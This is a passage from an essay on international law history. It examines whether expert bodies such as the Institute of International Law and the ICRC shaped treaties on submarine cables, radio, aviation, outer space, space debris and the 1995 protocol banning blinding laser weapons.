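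An earlier attempt to widen the Institute's membership suggests that adding a few members may not change how it votes. In 1961–63 its president, Henri Rolin, had the statutes changed to admit lawyers from newly independent countries. Dezalay sees a defensive motive, since the old members were alarmed at the falling number of Europeans on the International Court and wanted the Institute to remain the source of its judges. After the newcomers joined, rapporteurs began to take developing countries into account when drafting texts on foreign investment and trade. But Abi-Saab reports that when it came to concrete solutions, majorities in the full Institute tended to return to old positions.

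The complaint applies less directly to the other bodies. The International Law Association has open membership and over 65 branches, though much smaller committees do the drafting. The ICRC's governing Assembly is entirely Swiss, but states told the ICRC to work with experts from different regions and legal systems on its customary law study.

### Which governments should object

If states decide, an expert text should fail when a major power opposes it, however well drafted it is, and should make progress once that power changes its mind. But objecting powers may be unable to stop a treaty. In 1997 most of the world's governments agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines without the United States, Russia or China. Objecting powers can still stay out of a treaty, and they can block it where delegates decide by consensus.

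If states resist experts' resolutions because the experts speak for too few, the resistance should come from states whose lawyers had no part in the drafting, and those states should prefer a forum of their own. Two earlier episodes partly fit this pattern. Dunoff, summarising an essay by Juan Pablo Scarfi, describes how jurists in the Americas set up the American Institute of International Law partly in reaction against the European bodies. It dissolved in 1943, but its work helped to shape the Charter of the Organization of American States. Dezalay recounts that newly independent states shunned the International Court after its decisions on self-determination in the mid-1960s. The objections to the Tallinn Manual, an expert text on cyber operations, are a closer parallel, because neither earlier episode involved governments rejecting an expert resolution.

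The dispute over the ICRC study fits only the first prediction. The United States objected to the study even though Theodore Meron, an American, sat on its steering committee, and Bellinger and Haynes quoted him in support of their reading of "specially affected". Evidence for the second prediction is harder to find. A government that dislikes a rule has a motive to complain about who wrote it, so the complaint is more believable from a state that the rule would have helped.

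## Cables, radio, aircraft and spacecraft: whose rules did the treaties adopt?

We can check the claim that experts write the first draft of the law against four civil technologies. For cables, radio and spacecraft, governments were circulating proposals before the Institute of International Law voted on anything. The Institute acted first only on aircraft, and governments then adopted nearly the opposite principle.

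### Submarine telegraph cables

By the late 1870s private companies owned about 60,000 nautical miles of submarine cable, and anyone who cut a cable in mid-ocean would probably have gone unpunished. National laws covered telegraph lines on land and, arguably, in coastal waters. Louis Renault, a Paris law teacher whom the Institute had appointed rapporteur, found only one statute, in Argentina, that might apply farther out at sea.

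According to Renault's report in the Institut de Droit International's yearbook for 1879–80, the United States government proposed a cable treaty before the Institut took up the subject. Late in 1869 it sent other powers a draft convention and suggested a conference in Washington. Most European governments were willing to attend. Britain and France, where the Atlantic cables came ashore, were less enthusiastic, and then the Franco-Prussian War ended the discussion. At a telegraph conference in Rome in 1871, a Norwegian delegate asked for a committee on a cable treaty but withdrew the request when others objected that the conference could deal only with administrative questions. Cyrus Field, the American promoter of the Atlantic cable, persuaded the delegates to declare that the subject deserved governments' attention. Italy passed the declaration on, and only Austria-Hungary replied.

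The Institute had an argument about what the treaty should contain, though it had not put cables on the agenda. Under the American draft, anyone who deliberately destroyed a cable on the high seas would count as a pirate, whom any navy could seize and any party to the treaty could try. The Austro-Hungarian government liked the analogy, as did Cyrus Field's brother David Dudley Field, a member of the Institute, who had written it into his own draft code.

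Renault thought piracy was a bad analogy for cable-cutting. French law punished piracy with death or hard labour, which seemed excessive for a businessman who had cut a competitor's cable. The piracy rule also would not have covered captains or fishermen who damaged cables through carelessness. Britain, despite its influence, had failed to persuade other states to treat the slave trade as piracy, so Renault doubted that they would do so for cable-cutting. He proposed a separate offence, with lighter penalties, that covered negligence as well as intent. Under his proposal, warships of any state could arrest suspects, but only the courts of the suspects' own country could try them.

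The Institute adopted a condensed version on 5 September 1879 in *Protection internationale, en temps de paix et en temps de guerre*. It recommended that states agree to make damaging cables on the high seas an offence under the law of nations, define the offence precisely and set the penalties. It kept Renault's division, under which any navy could make arrests and the courts of the ship's own country would hold trials.

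Delegates met in Paris in the autumns of 1882 and 1883, and 26 states signed a convention on 14 March 1884. The final text follows Renault's position on each point where he had disagreed with the American draft, and it drops the draft's reference to piracy. Article II, as published in the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables*, makes it an offence to break a cable "wilfully or by culpable negligence". The states promised to punish offenders with fines or imprisonment, and they gave jurisdiction to the courts of the ship's country.

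The delegates did not give warships the power of arrest that the Institute had suggested. Under article X, naval officers who suspect an offence may only check the ship's nationality papers and write a formal statement of the facts. Belgium's foreign minister told parliament, in the Chambre des Représentants' *Convention internationale pour la protection des câbles télégraphiques sous-marins*, that articles 9 to 11 resembled provisions of a convention on policing North Sea fisheries, concluded in The Hague in May 1882. The delegates therefore had a recent government model for enforcement. The Institute's resolution also has no counterpart to the clauses on signals, on the distance to keep from cable-laying ships, or on compensation for fishermen who sacrifice an anchor or a net.

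The rest plausibly came from Renault, but it may instead have come from domestic law. The resolution was three years old when the delegates first met, Renault taught in the city where they met, and the report's stated aim was to give diplomats a starting point. However, French and German law already punished both deliberate and careless damage to land telegraphs with ordinary penalties, and states normally tried crimes committed aboard their own ships. Delegates who simply extended domestic law out to sea would have written much the same rules.

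The official statements do not support the case for the Institute's influence. The Belgian minister said that people had often pointed out the gap in the law, but he named no one. Lord Edmond Fitzmaurice told the Commons in February 1884 that the draft was the delegates' work, according to Hansard. Ministers seldom credit outsiders, so these statements are only weak evidence against the Institute. On balance, the professors may have helped defeat the piracy idea, but the treaty would very likely have existed without them.

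The Institute had no success on cables in wartime. The American draft would have kept the convention in force during war, which Renault called frighteningly simple. It would have meant, for example, that Britain and the United States let the cables between them carry on as usual while at war with each other. After going through the possible cases, Renault concluded that a cable was truly inviolable only if it joined two neutral territories. The Institute adopted that rule and added a wish that armies would interrupt other cables no more than necessary and repair the damage afterwards. It kept the text modest because Renault had warned against rules that statesmen would never accept, but governments did not accept this one either. Article XV left belligerents entirely free, and Britain added a declaration that a belligerent could act "as if the Convention did not exist".

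The Institute set out fuller rules in *Câbles sous-marins en temps de guerre* (1902). Five years later, governments at The Hague agreed that an occupying army could seize or destroy a cable linking occupied and neutral territory only in cases of absolute necessity, and had to restore it and pay compensation when peace came. This rule resembles the Institute's 1879 wish, and Renault attended the conference as a French delegate. But the Danish government had raised the protection of shore-end cables at Brussels in 1874, before the Institute had studied the subject. In *Câbles sous-marins* (1927), the Institute could only hope that states would ratify additional rules drawn up by a London conference in 1913.

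The 1884 convention is still in force for 36 states, according to *Submarine Cables*, a page from NOAA, the US government's ocean agency. The preference for the ship's own courts has lasted too, and it can stop other states from prosecuting. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed a case against officers of the tanker *Eagle S*, whom prosecutors accused of dragging an anchor across Baltic cables. The court held that only the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries could try them.

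### Radio

Governments had a three-year head start over the expert legal bodies on radio. In the early 1900s the Marconi company, which dominated the business, refused to exchange messages with ships that used rival equipment. The German government called a conference in Berlin in August 1903, where most delegates accepted that coastal stations should exchange messages with every ship, whatever equipment it used. Britain and Italy, which had agreements with Marconi, withheld their support. The full conference opened in Berlin on 3 October 1906.

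The Institute took up wireless telegraphy at its Ghent session in September 1906, only weeks before the Berlin radiotelegraph conference. Its rapporteur, the French lawyer Paul Fauchille, started from the principle that the air is free and that states have only the rights over it that they need for their own preservation. It followed that each state could block radio waves above its territory as far as its security required, but had to tell other governments when it did so. Where no special rule existed, the ordinary telegraph rules would apply.

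Almost none of the Ghent text is in the convention that governments signed in Berlin on 3 November. Its central clause obliged coastal and ship stations to exchange messages regardless of the system they used, and the convention also gave priority to distress calls. Governments were fighting about the first rule, but the Ghent text had no equivalent of it. The Berlin delegates adopted no principle about the freedom of the air.

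The two texts overlap in one place. The Berlin delegates extended parts of the 1875 St Petersburg telegraph convention to radio, including one article that let a government stop private messages it thought dangerous and another that let it suspend the service if it immediately informed the other governments. These articles resemble the Institute's rule on blocking and notification, but both groups were drawing on the 1875 convention, which Renault had quoted at length in the 1879 cable report.

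The Ghent resolution would have come too late to matter much even if it had been excellent. It also dealt with who, if anyone, owned the air, whereas governments wanted to know whether a company could keep its network closed to competitors.

### Aircraft

That question mattered much more for flying. Fauchille had argued since 1901 that nobody can occupy the air, any more than the high seas, so it must be free except for a protective zone near the ground. At Ghent the English professor John Westlake, who had sat on the cable committee in 1879, proposed instead that a state have sovereignty over the air above its soil, subject to a right of harmless passage for balloons and other machines. The members rejected his proposal.

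Governments first tried to write an aviation treaty in Paris in 1910, after German balloons had repeatedly come down on French soil. The Institute's principle was already four years old, so on timing this is the strongest case for the experts' influence. The delegates agreed on much, including registration, identification marks and pilot certificates, but talks broke down over whether a state had to admit foreign aircraft on the same terms as its own. Britain wanted to keep the power to refuse. The conference adjourned and never met again.

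The Institute restated its position in Madrid in 1911, in the resolution on the legal status of aircraft that members later recalled in *Conflicts of Laws in the Law of the Air* (1963). International air traffic was free, except that the states below could take measures for their own security and for the safety of their inhabitants and property. Each aircraft was to have a single nationality, that of the country that had registered it. (The same resolution also had a short passage on air warfare.)

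The ILA took the other side. Its 1913 conference, also in Madrid, resolved that every state had the right to impose whatever prohibitions and restrictions it thought proper on aircraft above its territory. Subject to that right, states ought to let foreign aircraft pass freely. Governments had now received contradictory advice from two respected expert bodies within two and a half years.

The First World War broke out the next year, and neutral countries such as the Netherlands and Switzerland closed their skies and fired on aircraft that strayed in. At the Paris peace conference the Allies set up an aeronautical commission. Its convention, signed on 13 October 1919, begins by recognizing that every power has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. In article 2 the parties promised one another's aircraft freedom of innocent passage in peacetime, but under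 article 3 each could close particular zones for military reasons or public safety.

The Institute's case for freedom of the air failed because its comparison with the high seas was weak from the start. A foreign ship on the high seas is far from any capital, while an aircraft can fly directly over one with a camera or a bomb. The Institute knew this and included a security exception, but someone had to decide what security required. If each state decided for itself, foreign aircraft would have only the freedom that state chose to allow, which amounts to sovereignty. No general staff would have agreed to let anyone else decide. After four years of bombing raids, the exception was the only part of the rule that governments cared about.

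The 1919 treaty rejected the Institute's rule, but the two differed less than one would think from the slogans. Under either text, a French pilot on a peaceful flight could normally have crossed Belgium. The Institute's rule would have required Belgium to have a reason to keep the pilot out, whereas under the treaty the pilot needed Belgium's promise, which Belgium could withdraw by leaving the treaty. This difference became more important as commercial aviation grew. When states replaced the 1919 treaty with the Chicago Convention in 1944, they kept the sovereignty clause almost word for word and required airlines to get permission for scheduled international services.

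The ILA's 1913 resolution has the same two-step structure as articles 1 and 2 of the treaty, but neither the structure nor the policy originated with the ILA. Westlake had proposed the structure in 1906, and the British government had defended the power to exclude since 1910. Parliament had also passed acts in 1911 and 1913 that let ministers close areas of British airspace. The ILA, which had its headquarters in London, was therefore endorsing a policy that a major power had already put into law. In 1919 Britain had the largest air force in the world and a seat on the commission, and its position did not depend on the resolution.

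One rule from the Madrid text of 1911 reappeared in the 1919 convention. An aircraft has one nationality, that of the state that registers it. The Institute may deserve some credit for this, but ships had long followed much the same rule, and any maritime lawyer could have suggested it.

### Outer space

Judging only by the dates, the experts appear to have had great success in shaping space law. On 11 September 1963, in Brussels, the Institute adopted *The Legal Regime of Outer Space* (1963), fifteen principles that it hoped to see in a generally accepted treaty or declaration. The rapporteur was Wilfred Jenks, a British lawyer and senior official of the International Labour Organization. On 13 December governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963), resolution 1962 (XVIII). Most of its principles went into the Outer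 Space Treaty of 1967.

The governments' earlier texts weaken this impression. President Eisenhower had proposed a ban on national claims to celestial bodies in September 1960, and in December 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously extended the idea to outer space as a whole. According to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (1962), the Soviet government submitted a draft declaration of principles in June 1962 to its legal sub-committee, chaired by the Polish jurist Manfred Lachs. American and British drafts followed in December. That month the General Assembly regretted that the committee had still made no recommendations on legal questions, including liability for accidents and the return of astronauts. The preamble to the Institute's resolution refers to the General Assembly's 1961 and 1962 resolutions.

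| Subject | Governments before September 1963 | Institute, September 1963 | Declaration of 1963 and treaty of 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | No national appropriation (General Assembly, 1961); no claims of sovereignty (Soviet draft) | No appropriation "of any kind" | No national appropriation, whether by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or other means |
| Responsibility | Only states may operate in space (Soviet draft); the launching state is responsible (US draft) | Every launch needs a state's authority, and that state ensures compliance with the rules | States answer for public and private activities, and must authorise and supervise private ones |
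| Liability | The launching state or organisation pays for damage on Earth or in the air (US draft) | The launching state pays for any damage, regardless of fault | States that launch, procure a launch or provide the site are liable for damage on Earth, in the air or in space; fault not mentioned |

The Institute followed the General Assembly on appropriation, but its ban on "any kind of appropriation" would quite clearly have covered companies and individuals. Governments kept the word "national" in the treaty, and lawyers have argued since about how far the ban covers private claims. In 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens rights over resources they extract in space, on the view that this is compatible with the treaty. That law would have been much harder to defend under the Institute's wording.

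The responsibility clause is the most promising place to look for the experts' influence, because the superpowers disagreed most about it. The Soviet draft reserved space activities for states. The United States could not accept that, since the telephone company AT&T had paid for the Telstar satellite, launched in July 1962, and Congress was setting up a private company to run satellite communications. The compromise admitted private operators and made their governments answerable for them. The Institute's second principle, adopted three months before the declaration, takes the same middle position.

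Still, this was the obvious compromise, and the declaration's key legal phrases, on authorisation and "continuing supervision", do not come from the Institute. American and Soviet diplomats settled much of the text between themselves that autumn, before the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space submitted the agreed draft on 2 December. The declaration is closer to the Institute's position on international organisations. The Institute wanted member states to remain responsible for what their organisation did in space, and the declaration makes both the organisation and its participating states responsible. Here too, the Soviet government, which distrusted Western consortia, had its own reasons to want states held responsible.

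The American draft of December 1962 already contained the core of the liability clause. The Institute's distinctive contribution was to make the launching state pay "irrespective of fault". Governments did not address fault in the declaration or the 1967 treaty, but they did in the Liability Convention of 1972. It makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but liable only for fault when its object damages another state's spacecraft. Part of the Institute's rule therefore became law nine years later. However, governments had been discussing accidents in the legal sub-committee since 1962, and strict liability for dangerous activities was familiar from domestic law.

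The resolution was least successful in achieving members' most ambitious aim, that outer space be used for "exclusively peaceful purposes". Both superpowers were already flying reconnaissance satellites, and in 1967 they accepted that restriction only for the Moon and other celestial bodies. In orbit they banned nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, but not other military uses.

The case for the experts' influence is stronger for their ideas in general than for this resolution. Jenks had been writing since 1956, the year before the first satellite, that sovereignty could not extend into space, and the ILA passed a resolution against such sovereignty in August 1960, a month before Eisenhower's speech. Officials who drafted the early government texts may well have absorbed these arguments. Another model, the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, came from governments themselves and froze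 territorial claims to a continent.

### Space debris

The Institute's tenth principle, which received little attention in 1963, was that launching states should, where practicable, fit their satellites with a device for recovering them at the end of their useful life. Failing that, they should at least silence the satellite's radio and eliminate its "other effects". Governments omitted this principle from the declaration and the treaty, and over the following decades they and their contractors left dead satellites and fragments in low orbit.

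In August 1994, at Buenos Aires, the International Law Association (ILA) adopted a draft treaty, the International Instrument on the Protection of the Environment from Damage Caused by Space Debris. It defined debris, which the UN treaties do not. It would have obliged states to prevent debris, to inform and consult one another, and to pay for the damage debris caused. A state that lost a satellite to debris would have been in a stronger position than under the 1972 Liability Convention, which requires it to prove fault. Proving fault is difficult, and neither government brought a claim after a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one in February 2009.

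No treaty followed. The UN space committee works by consensus and includes all the main launching states, which had little wish to accept new liabilities for objects already in orbit. Its scientific sub-committee had put debris on its agenda earlier in 1994, and the subject stayed largely with the engineers. In 2002 a group of national space agencies, the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, issued technical guidelines on avoiding explosions and clearing old objects out of crowded orbits. The UN committee adopted a shorter, voluntary set in 2007. Governments took this advice from experts they employed, who were not asking them to accept new liabilities.

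The ILA's drafts on underwater cultural heritage and space debris came from the same Buenos Aires conference, but only the heritage draft led to a treaty. The drafters' standing can hardly explain the difference. UNESCO took up the heritage draft and carried it into a negotiation that states could finish by majority vote, which they did over the objections or abstentions of several maritime powers. The debris draft had no such sponsor, and any launching state could block agreement in the only forum available.

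## Blinding lasers: how an expert inquiry led to a ban

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 framework treaty to which states add separate protocols on particular weapons. In October 1995 they added a fourth, which prohibits the use of laser weapons designed to blind people. Because the CCW works by consensus, any party could have blocked the ban, just as any launching state could block a treaty on space debris. The protocol is the best-known case of outside specialists helping to get a weapon banned before armies had put it into wide use. It grew out of evidence that lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gathered, published and argued from, rather than out of an adopted expert resolution, and the United States government supplied much of the wording.

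### A weapon most governments thought was science fiction

Armies began using lasers in the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. These lasers can also blind people. Peters (1996) explains in *Blinding Laser Weapons* that visible and near-infrared beams pass through the front of the eye, which focuses them onto the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back. US Army lawyers estimated that this focusing concentrates the energy about 100,000 times, enough to burn the retina beyond repair. Binoculars worsen the injury because they collect more light and send it into the eye.

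The Swedish government first proposed a ban in 1973 (Arkin, 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). A few delegations raised lasers again at the conference that produced the CCW, but found little support. In October 1986 Sweden and Switzerland took the issue to the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent. They noted in a draft resolution that armies could use lasers to blind people permanently and that such use "may be considered already prohibited".

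The fullest account of what followed is *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by an ICRC lawyer who took part. She wanted a ban, and no complete official record of the negotiations existed when she wrote. She recalls that a few states with an interest in the weapons opposed the 1986 draft, while most of the others knew nothing about them and thought they were science fiction. The Conference settled for a general appeal to governments to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the subject at the UN in each of the next two years without making progress.

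The army lawyer W. Hays Parks set out the legal basis for American opposition in the United States' *Memorandum of Law* (1988). The law of war forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Parks argued that lasers should be compared with other battlefield weapons, such as shell fragments and landmines, which also cause blindness and are more likely to kill. Since armies may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, he saw no duty to choose weapons whose wounds heal by the end of the war. He also thought a ban would have absurd results, because a laser guiding a missile towards a tank could lawfully blind a soldier riding on it, yet nobody could aim a laser at another soldier walking ten metres away.

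Parks also counted Sweden's failures as evidence, reasoning that nobody would need a new rule against blinding lasers if they were already illegal. The inference is weak, because governments often write a treaty to settle a point in dispute. Still, proposing a rule before it has support carries a risk, since opponents can cite its rejection as proof that the law allows what the sponsors wanted to forbid.

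### The four expert meetings

After the 1986 conference, ICRC staff searched military journals for signs that anyone was developing lasers to blind people. They found several, and then held four meetings.

The ICRC's first expert meeting on blinding lasers, in June 1989, brought together weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers. The ICRC asked them whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapons in quantity, whether the weapons would usually blind people, whether the law already forbade them, and whether a new rule was possible or desirable. The participants recommended further study.

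At the second meeting, in May and June 1990, specialists in lasers and the eye examined the technical and medical questions. Participants in the meetings concluded that a beam strong enough to destroy an electronic sensor is about strong enough to damage an eye. They also concluded that designers could hardly guarantee that a weapon would only dazzle, because a beam that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one.

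The third meeting, in November 1990, dealt with the argument that it is better to be blinded than killed. Surgeons, other doctors and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries. Peters reports the main figures from the meetings. Conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days. Most soldiers blinded by a laser would therefore have survived being hit by a conventional weapon, many with wounds that healed. Sight provides 80 to 90 per cent of a person's sensory stimulation, and no prosthesis can replace it.

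The last meeting, in April 1991, covered law and policy. Thirty-seven government officials from 22 countries attended in a personal capacity, along with six of the scientists from the earlier meetings. They disagreed about whether the law already prohibited deliberate blinding with lasers. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood had told the first meeting that the existing legal test did not seem to cover the burden an injury places on society, though that burden might well persuade governments to make new law. The 1991 participants reached a similar position. Most favoured a new rule whatever the current law was, and they suggested an additional protocol to the CCW. They had identified the right forum almost two years before any government asked for a conference to review that treaty.

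The officials who attended could take the evidence back to their own ministries, which helps explain the experts' influence. But governments that sent someone may already have been more interested than the rest, which makes that influence harder to isolate.

The ICRC then tried the approach that had failed in 1986. It drafted a resolution for the next International Conference, planned for Budapest at the end of 1991, and sent it to all states for comment. The draft condemned blinding as a method of warfare and urged states not to produce weapons for that purpose. The organisers called off the meeting because of a dispute over Palestinian participation, so governments never negotiated the text. Early discussions had already shown that some governments were very reluctant. The Conference met in Geneva in December 1995, two months after the CCW parties had adopted the protocol, and could only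 welcome it.

### Onto the agenda

In 1993 the ICRC published the full findings of the four meetings in one volume and sent it to every state. In February of that year France had asked for a conference to review the CCW because of the public outcry over landmines, and most governments did not want lasers to distract from that issue. Sweden pressed hard for a chance to raise lasers. In December, 29 states signed a joint letter agreeing that the preparatory group could consider proposals on the convention's "existing or future Protocols" once it had made progress on landmines. Neither the letter nor the General Assembly's resolution mentioned lasers, but the letter's wording was broad enough for Sweden to raise them.

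Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a written proposal at the preparatory group's third meeting, in August 1994. Twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke approved of a ban on using lasers to blind. At the fourth meeting, in January 1995, the ban had 25 supporters, including Britain, France, India, Pakistan and Russia. Only the United States opposed having a protocol at all. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties for legitimate military lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

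Between those two meetings the ICRC had begun a public campaign, because the report on the four meetings was too long for most ministers or journalists. In September 1994 it issued an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. A companion paper answered sceptics' common questions. ICRC delegates visited governments, and national Red Cross societies lobbied their own politicians. The World Medical Association and groups representing blind people and war veterans joined the call for a ban. The European Parliament and the Organization of African Unity also backed a protocol in June 1995, both in resolutions mainly about landmines.

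### Two products and a change of mind in Washington

Two weapons then made the subject urgent. In spring 1995 a Chinese state company, Norinco, advertised a portable "laser disturber", the ZM-87, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco promised in its sales leaflet "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. Meanwhile the US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a laser mounted on an M16 rifle, which could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). Doswald-Beck writes that the news seemed discouraging at first but ultimately helped, because officials who had thought such weapons were far in the future now had to take them seriously.

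In May 1995 the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public. Its report also described a lack of oversight within the Pentagon, where the services seemed largely unaware of one another's projects.

Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had already urged the administration to support a ban, but President Clinton had replied in February that negotiations on lasers might divert attention from landmines. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. Pentagon officials argued over the question all summer. Some commanders also had doubts about using lasers. General Anthony Zinni, who oversaw the withdrawal of UN forces from Somalia early that year, had forbidden his troops to use experimental lasers to dazzle people.

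On 31 August the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 of the rifle-mounted systems and 25 low-power training versions. On 1 September Perry announced that the Department of Defense prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban their use. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that, legal or not, blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

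Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), published just before the review conference, welcomed the change but warned that officials seemed to have worded it to protect every existing American programme. The Army described the rifle-mounted laser as a device for disabling optical equipment. Its lawyers had concluded in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect the laser, because any harm to people was secondary. But on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the treaty, the deputy defence secretary ended the programme. The United States had spent, by some estimates, more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding one.

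### From "blinding" to "specifically designed"

Delegates in Vienna had four half-day sessions for the new protocol. The main provision had already changed several times by then.

| Date | Author | What the text would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | Sweden | Using laser beams against people with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging their eyesight |
| August 1994 | ICRC | "Blinding as a method of warfare", and using laser weapons against eyesight |
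| January 1995 | Chairman of the preparatory group | Using blinding beams against eyesight as a method of warfare, and using lasers "primarily designed to blind" |
| September 1995 | US Department of Defense | Lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision |
| October 1995 | Protocol IV | Using laser weapons specifically designed, as their only combat function or one of several, to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision |

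The ICRC wanted to ban blinding itself, as most participants in the 1991 meeting had recommended. Such a ban would have covered any future device that did the same harm. Several governments accepted a ban on blinding with lasers but rejected one that didn't name the weapon, so by January the first sentence of the ICRC's proposal was no longer under consideration.

The American phrase "specifically designed" became the core of Article 1, but delegations disagreed about what it meant. The French delegate took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", the British preferred "primarily", and the Americans said the word also covered lasers for which blinding was only one purpose. Most of the lasers that worried people were meant to attack both optical equipment and eyes. On the French reading, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving a blinding weapon another use. The ICRC's delegate argued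 that a prohibition should not depend on an ambiguous word that would also be hard to translate, and urged the others to write the American explanation into the article. The delegations agreed after consulting their capitals. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) therefore covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This wording, though based on the American explanation, is the ICRC's clearest contribution to the final text.

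Delegates disagreed more over the rule on how soldiers use other lasers. The chairman's draft would have banned using a blinding beam against people's eyes as a method of warfare. British and American delegates feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges, and the British said they would have to restrict ordinary lasers, which would make other weapons less accurate. The German delegate replied that governments should worry more about the victims. Germany proposed banning only orders to blind, but China objected that this would not cover soldiers who acted on their own initiative.

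A few delegations settled the matter in informal talks on the evening of 3 October. Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when they use lasers, including training their troops. The duty therefore falls on governments, not on individual soldiers, and no article states the general principle that deliberate blinding is wrong. Mexico and Ecuador said they read the protocol as containing that principle anyway, and the American delegation objected to such statements.

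The same evening's talks produced the main loophole. Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military lasers, and negotiators added the words "including laser systems used against optical equipment". A laser can destroy an electronic camera without blinding anyone, but a beam aimed at binoculars passes through the glass and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck and Peters, who attended for Human Rights Watch, both argue that such an injury is the direct result of the attack and so cannot count as incidental. Arkin read the text more pessimistically, as prohibiting only lasers used against the naked eye.

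### Sales, factories and the meaning of blindness

Austria proposed a ban on transferring the weapons to anyone, because a party could otherwise sell them to a state outside the treaty that would use them. Several delegations thought the wording on use was hard enough without this addition. But most others supported Austria, and the doubters agreed to ask their capitals for instructions. The ban on transfers was in the text by 5 October.

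Ten states also wanted to prohibit production, and four opposed it. The opponents said that such a ban would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate, and the German chairman, Wolfgang Hoffmann, agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. The objection had some force, since blinding lasers and lawful rangefinders have similar components. Doswald-Beck mentions no comparable demand for inspections to enforce the ban on transfers. Supporters of a production ban got only a note in the committee's report that they might return to the subject at a later conference. Negotiators also ran out of time for Austria's proposed article on compliance, which would only have obliged the parties to consult and cooperate when disputes arose.

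Eye specialists and diplomats each won part of the argument over how to define permanent blindness. The Austrian draft used the World Health Organization's category of "blindness and low vision", which starts below 20/200 on the Snellen scale, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight can see at 200. The American draft set the limit at 20/400, which would have covered only more severe injuries. The ICRC brought a leading specialist, Professor Marshall, to Vienna to explain that the Snellen scale was the wrong measure. It records how blurred a person's vision is, which suits cataracts, but a laser destroys patches of the retina. He recommended describing how badly the injury disables the victim instead.

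Some delegates insisted on a number so that they could tell whether someone had broken the treaty, and one added that weapons designers needed it too. Article 4 therefore combines a description close to the specialists' wording ("irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision" that is seriously disabling) with the 20/200 figure, which covers more injuries than the American figure would have.

### The treaty in force

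The review conference adopted Protocol IV on 13 October 1995. The protocol was to take effect six months after twenty parties to the CCW had consented to it (Carnahan and Robertson, *The Protocol On “Blinding Laser Weapons”*, 1996), and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. By then 27 states had ratified it, including France, Germany and Sweden but not Britain, China or the United States, according to the ICRC press release in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). The United States joined in 2009.

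The UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 111 parties to the protocol in March 2025, out of 128 for the CCW as a whole. Ninety states had accepted a 2001 amendment that extends the convention and its protocols to civil wars. The delegates in Vienna had agreed that the laser ban should cover such wars, but they left this out of the text because they had planned to copy the wording from the landmine rules, and talks on those rules had collapsed. In the mid-1990s the Pentagon believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria were interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. Of those five, only Iraq has since joined the CCW.

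Compliance appears to have been good. Crootof (2015) states in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no party has ever violated the protocol and that no state has used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) goes further, stating that nobody has produced them.

That second claim is too strong. The Americans had built prototypes, Norinco had advertised a product, and the British navy had put a "laser dazzle sight" on some warships in the early 1980s. Even the claim that armies had never used such weapons before the ban is uncertain. Human Rights Watch itself reported in 1995 that US military intelligence considered laser eye injuries in the Iran–Iraq war "highly probable". Violations would be hard to prove, because the treaty has no inspections and an accuser would have to show what a laser's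 designers intended.

The first serious attempt to read the treaty narrowly came within three weeks of its adoption. On 1 November 1995 Parks, who had written the 1988 memorandum, advised the Army that the parties had meant to prohibit only mass blinding and that a soldier could still lawfully blind an individual enemy with a laser. Leahy and Evans protested when they learned of his advice, and in May 1996 Perry rejected Parks's interpretation. Perry added that the Pentagon did not intend to pay to develop weapons it could not use, although the protocol does not forbid development.

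Lasers that dazzle without causing permanent damage remain lawful, and American forces used them in Iraq. In 2006, *The Army Lawyer* published an article titled "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons". New lasers with more than one use again raise the question of what a weapon was designed to do. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) discusses a Chinese laser of this kind and contrasts China's obligations with those of Indonesia, which has never joined the CCW.

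### Why governments agreed

Supporters of the treaty credit the ICRC's evidence, the public campaign or both for the ban. Others point to the change in US policy, or say that the weapon was not worth keeping. The order of events helps to judge these explanations.

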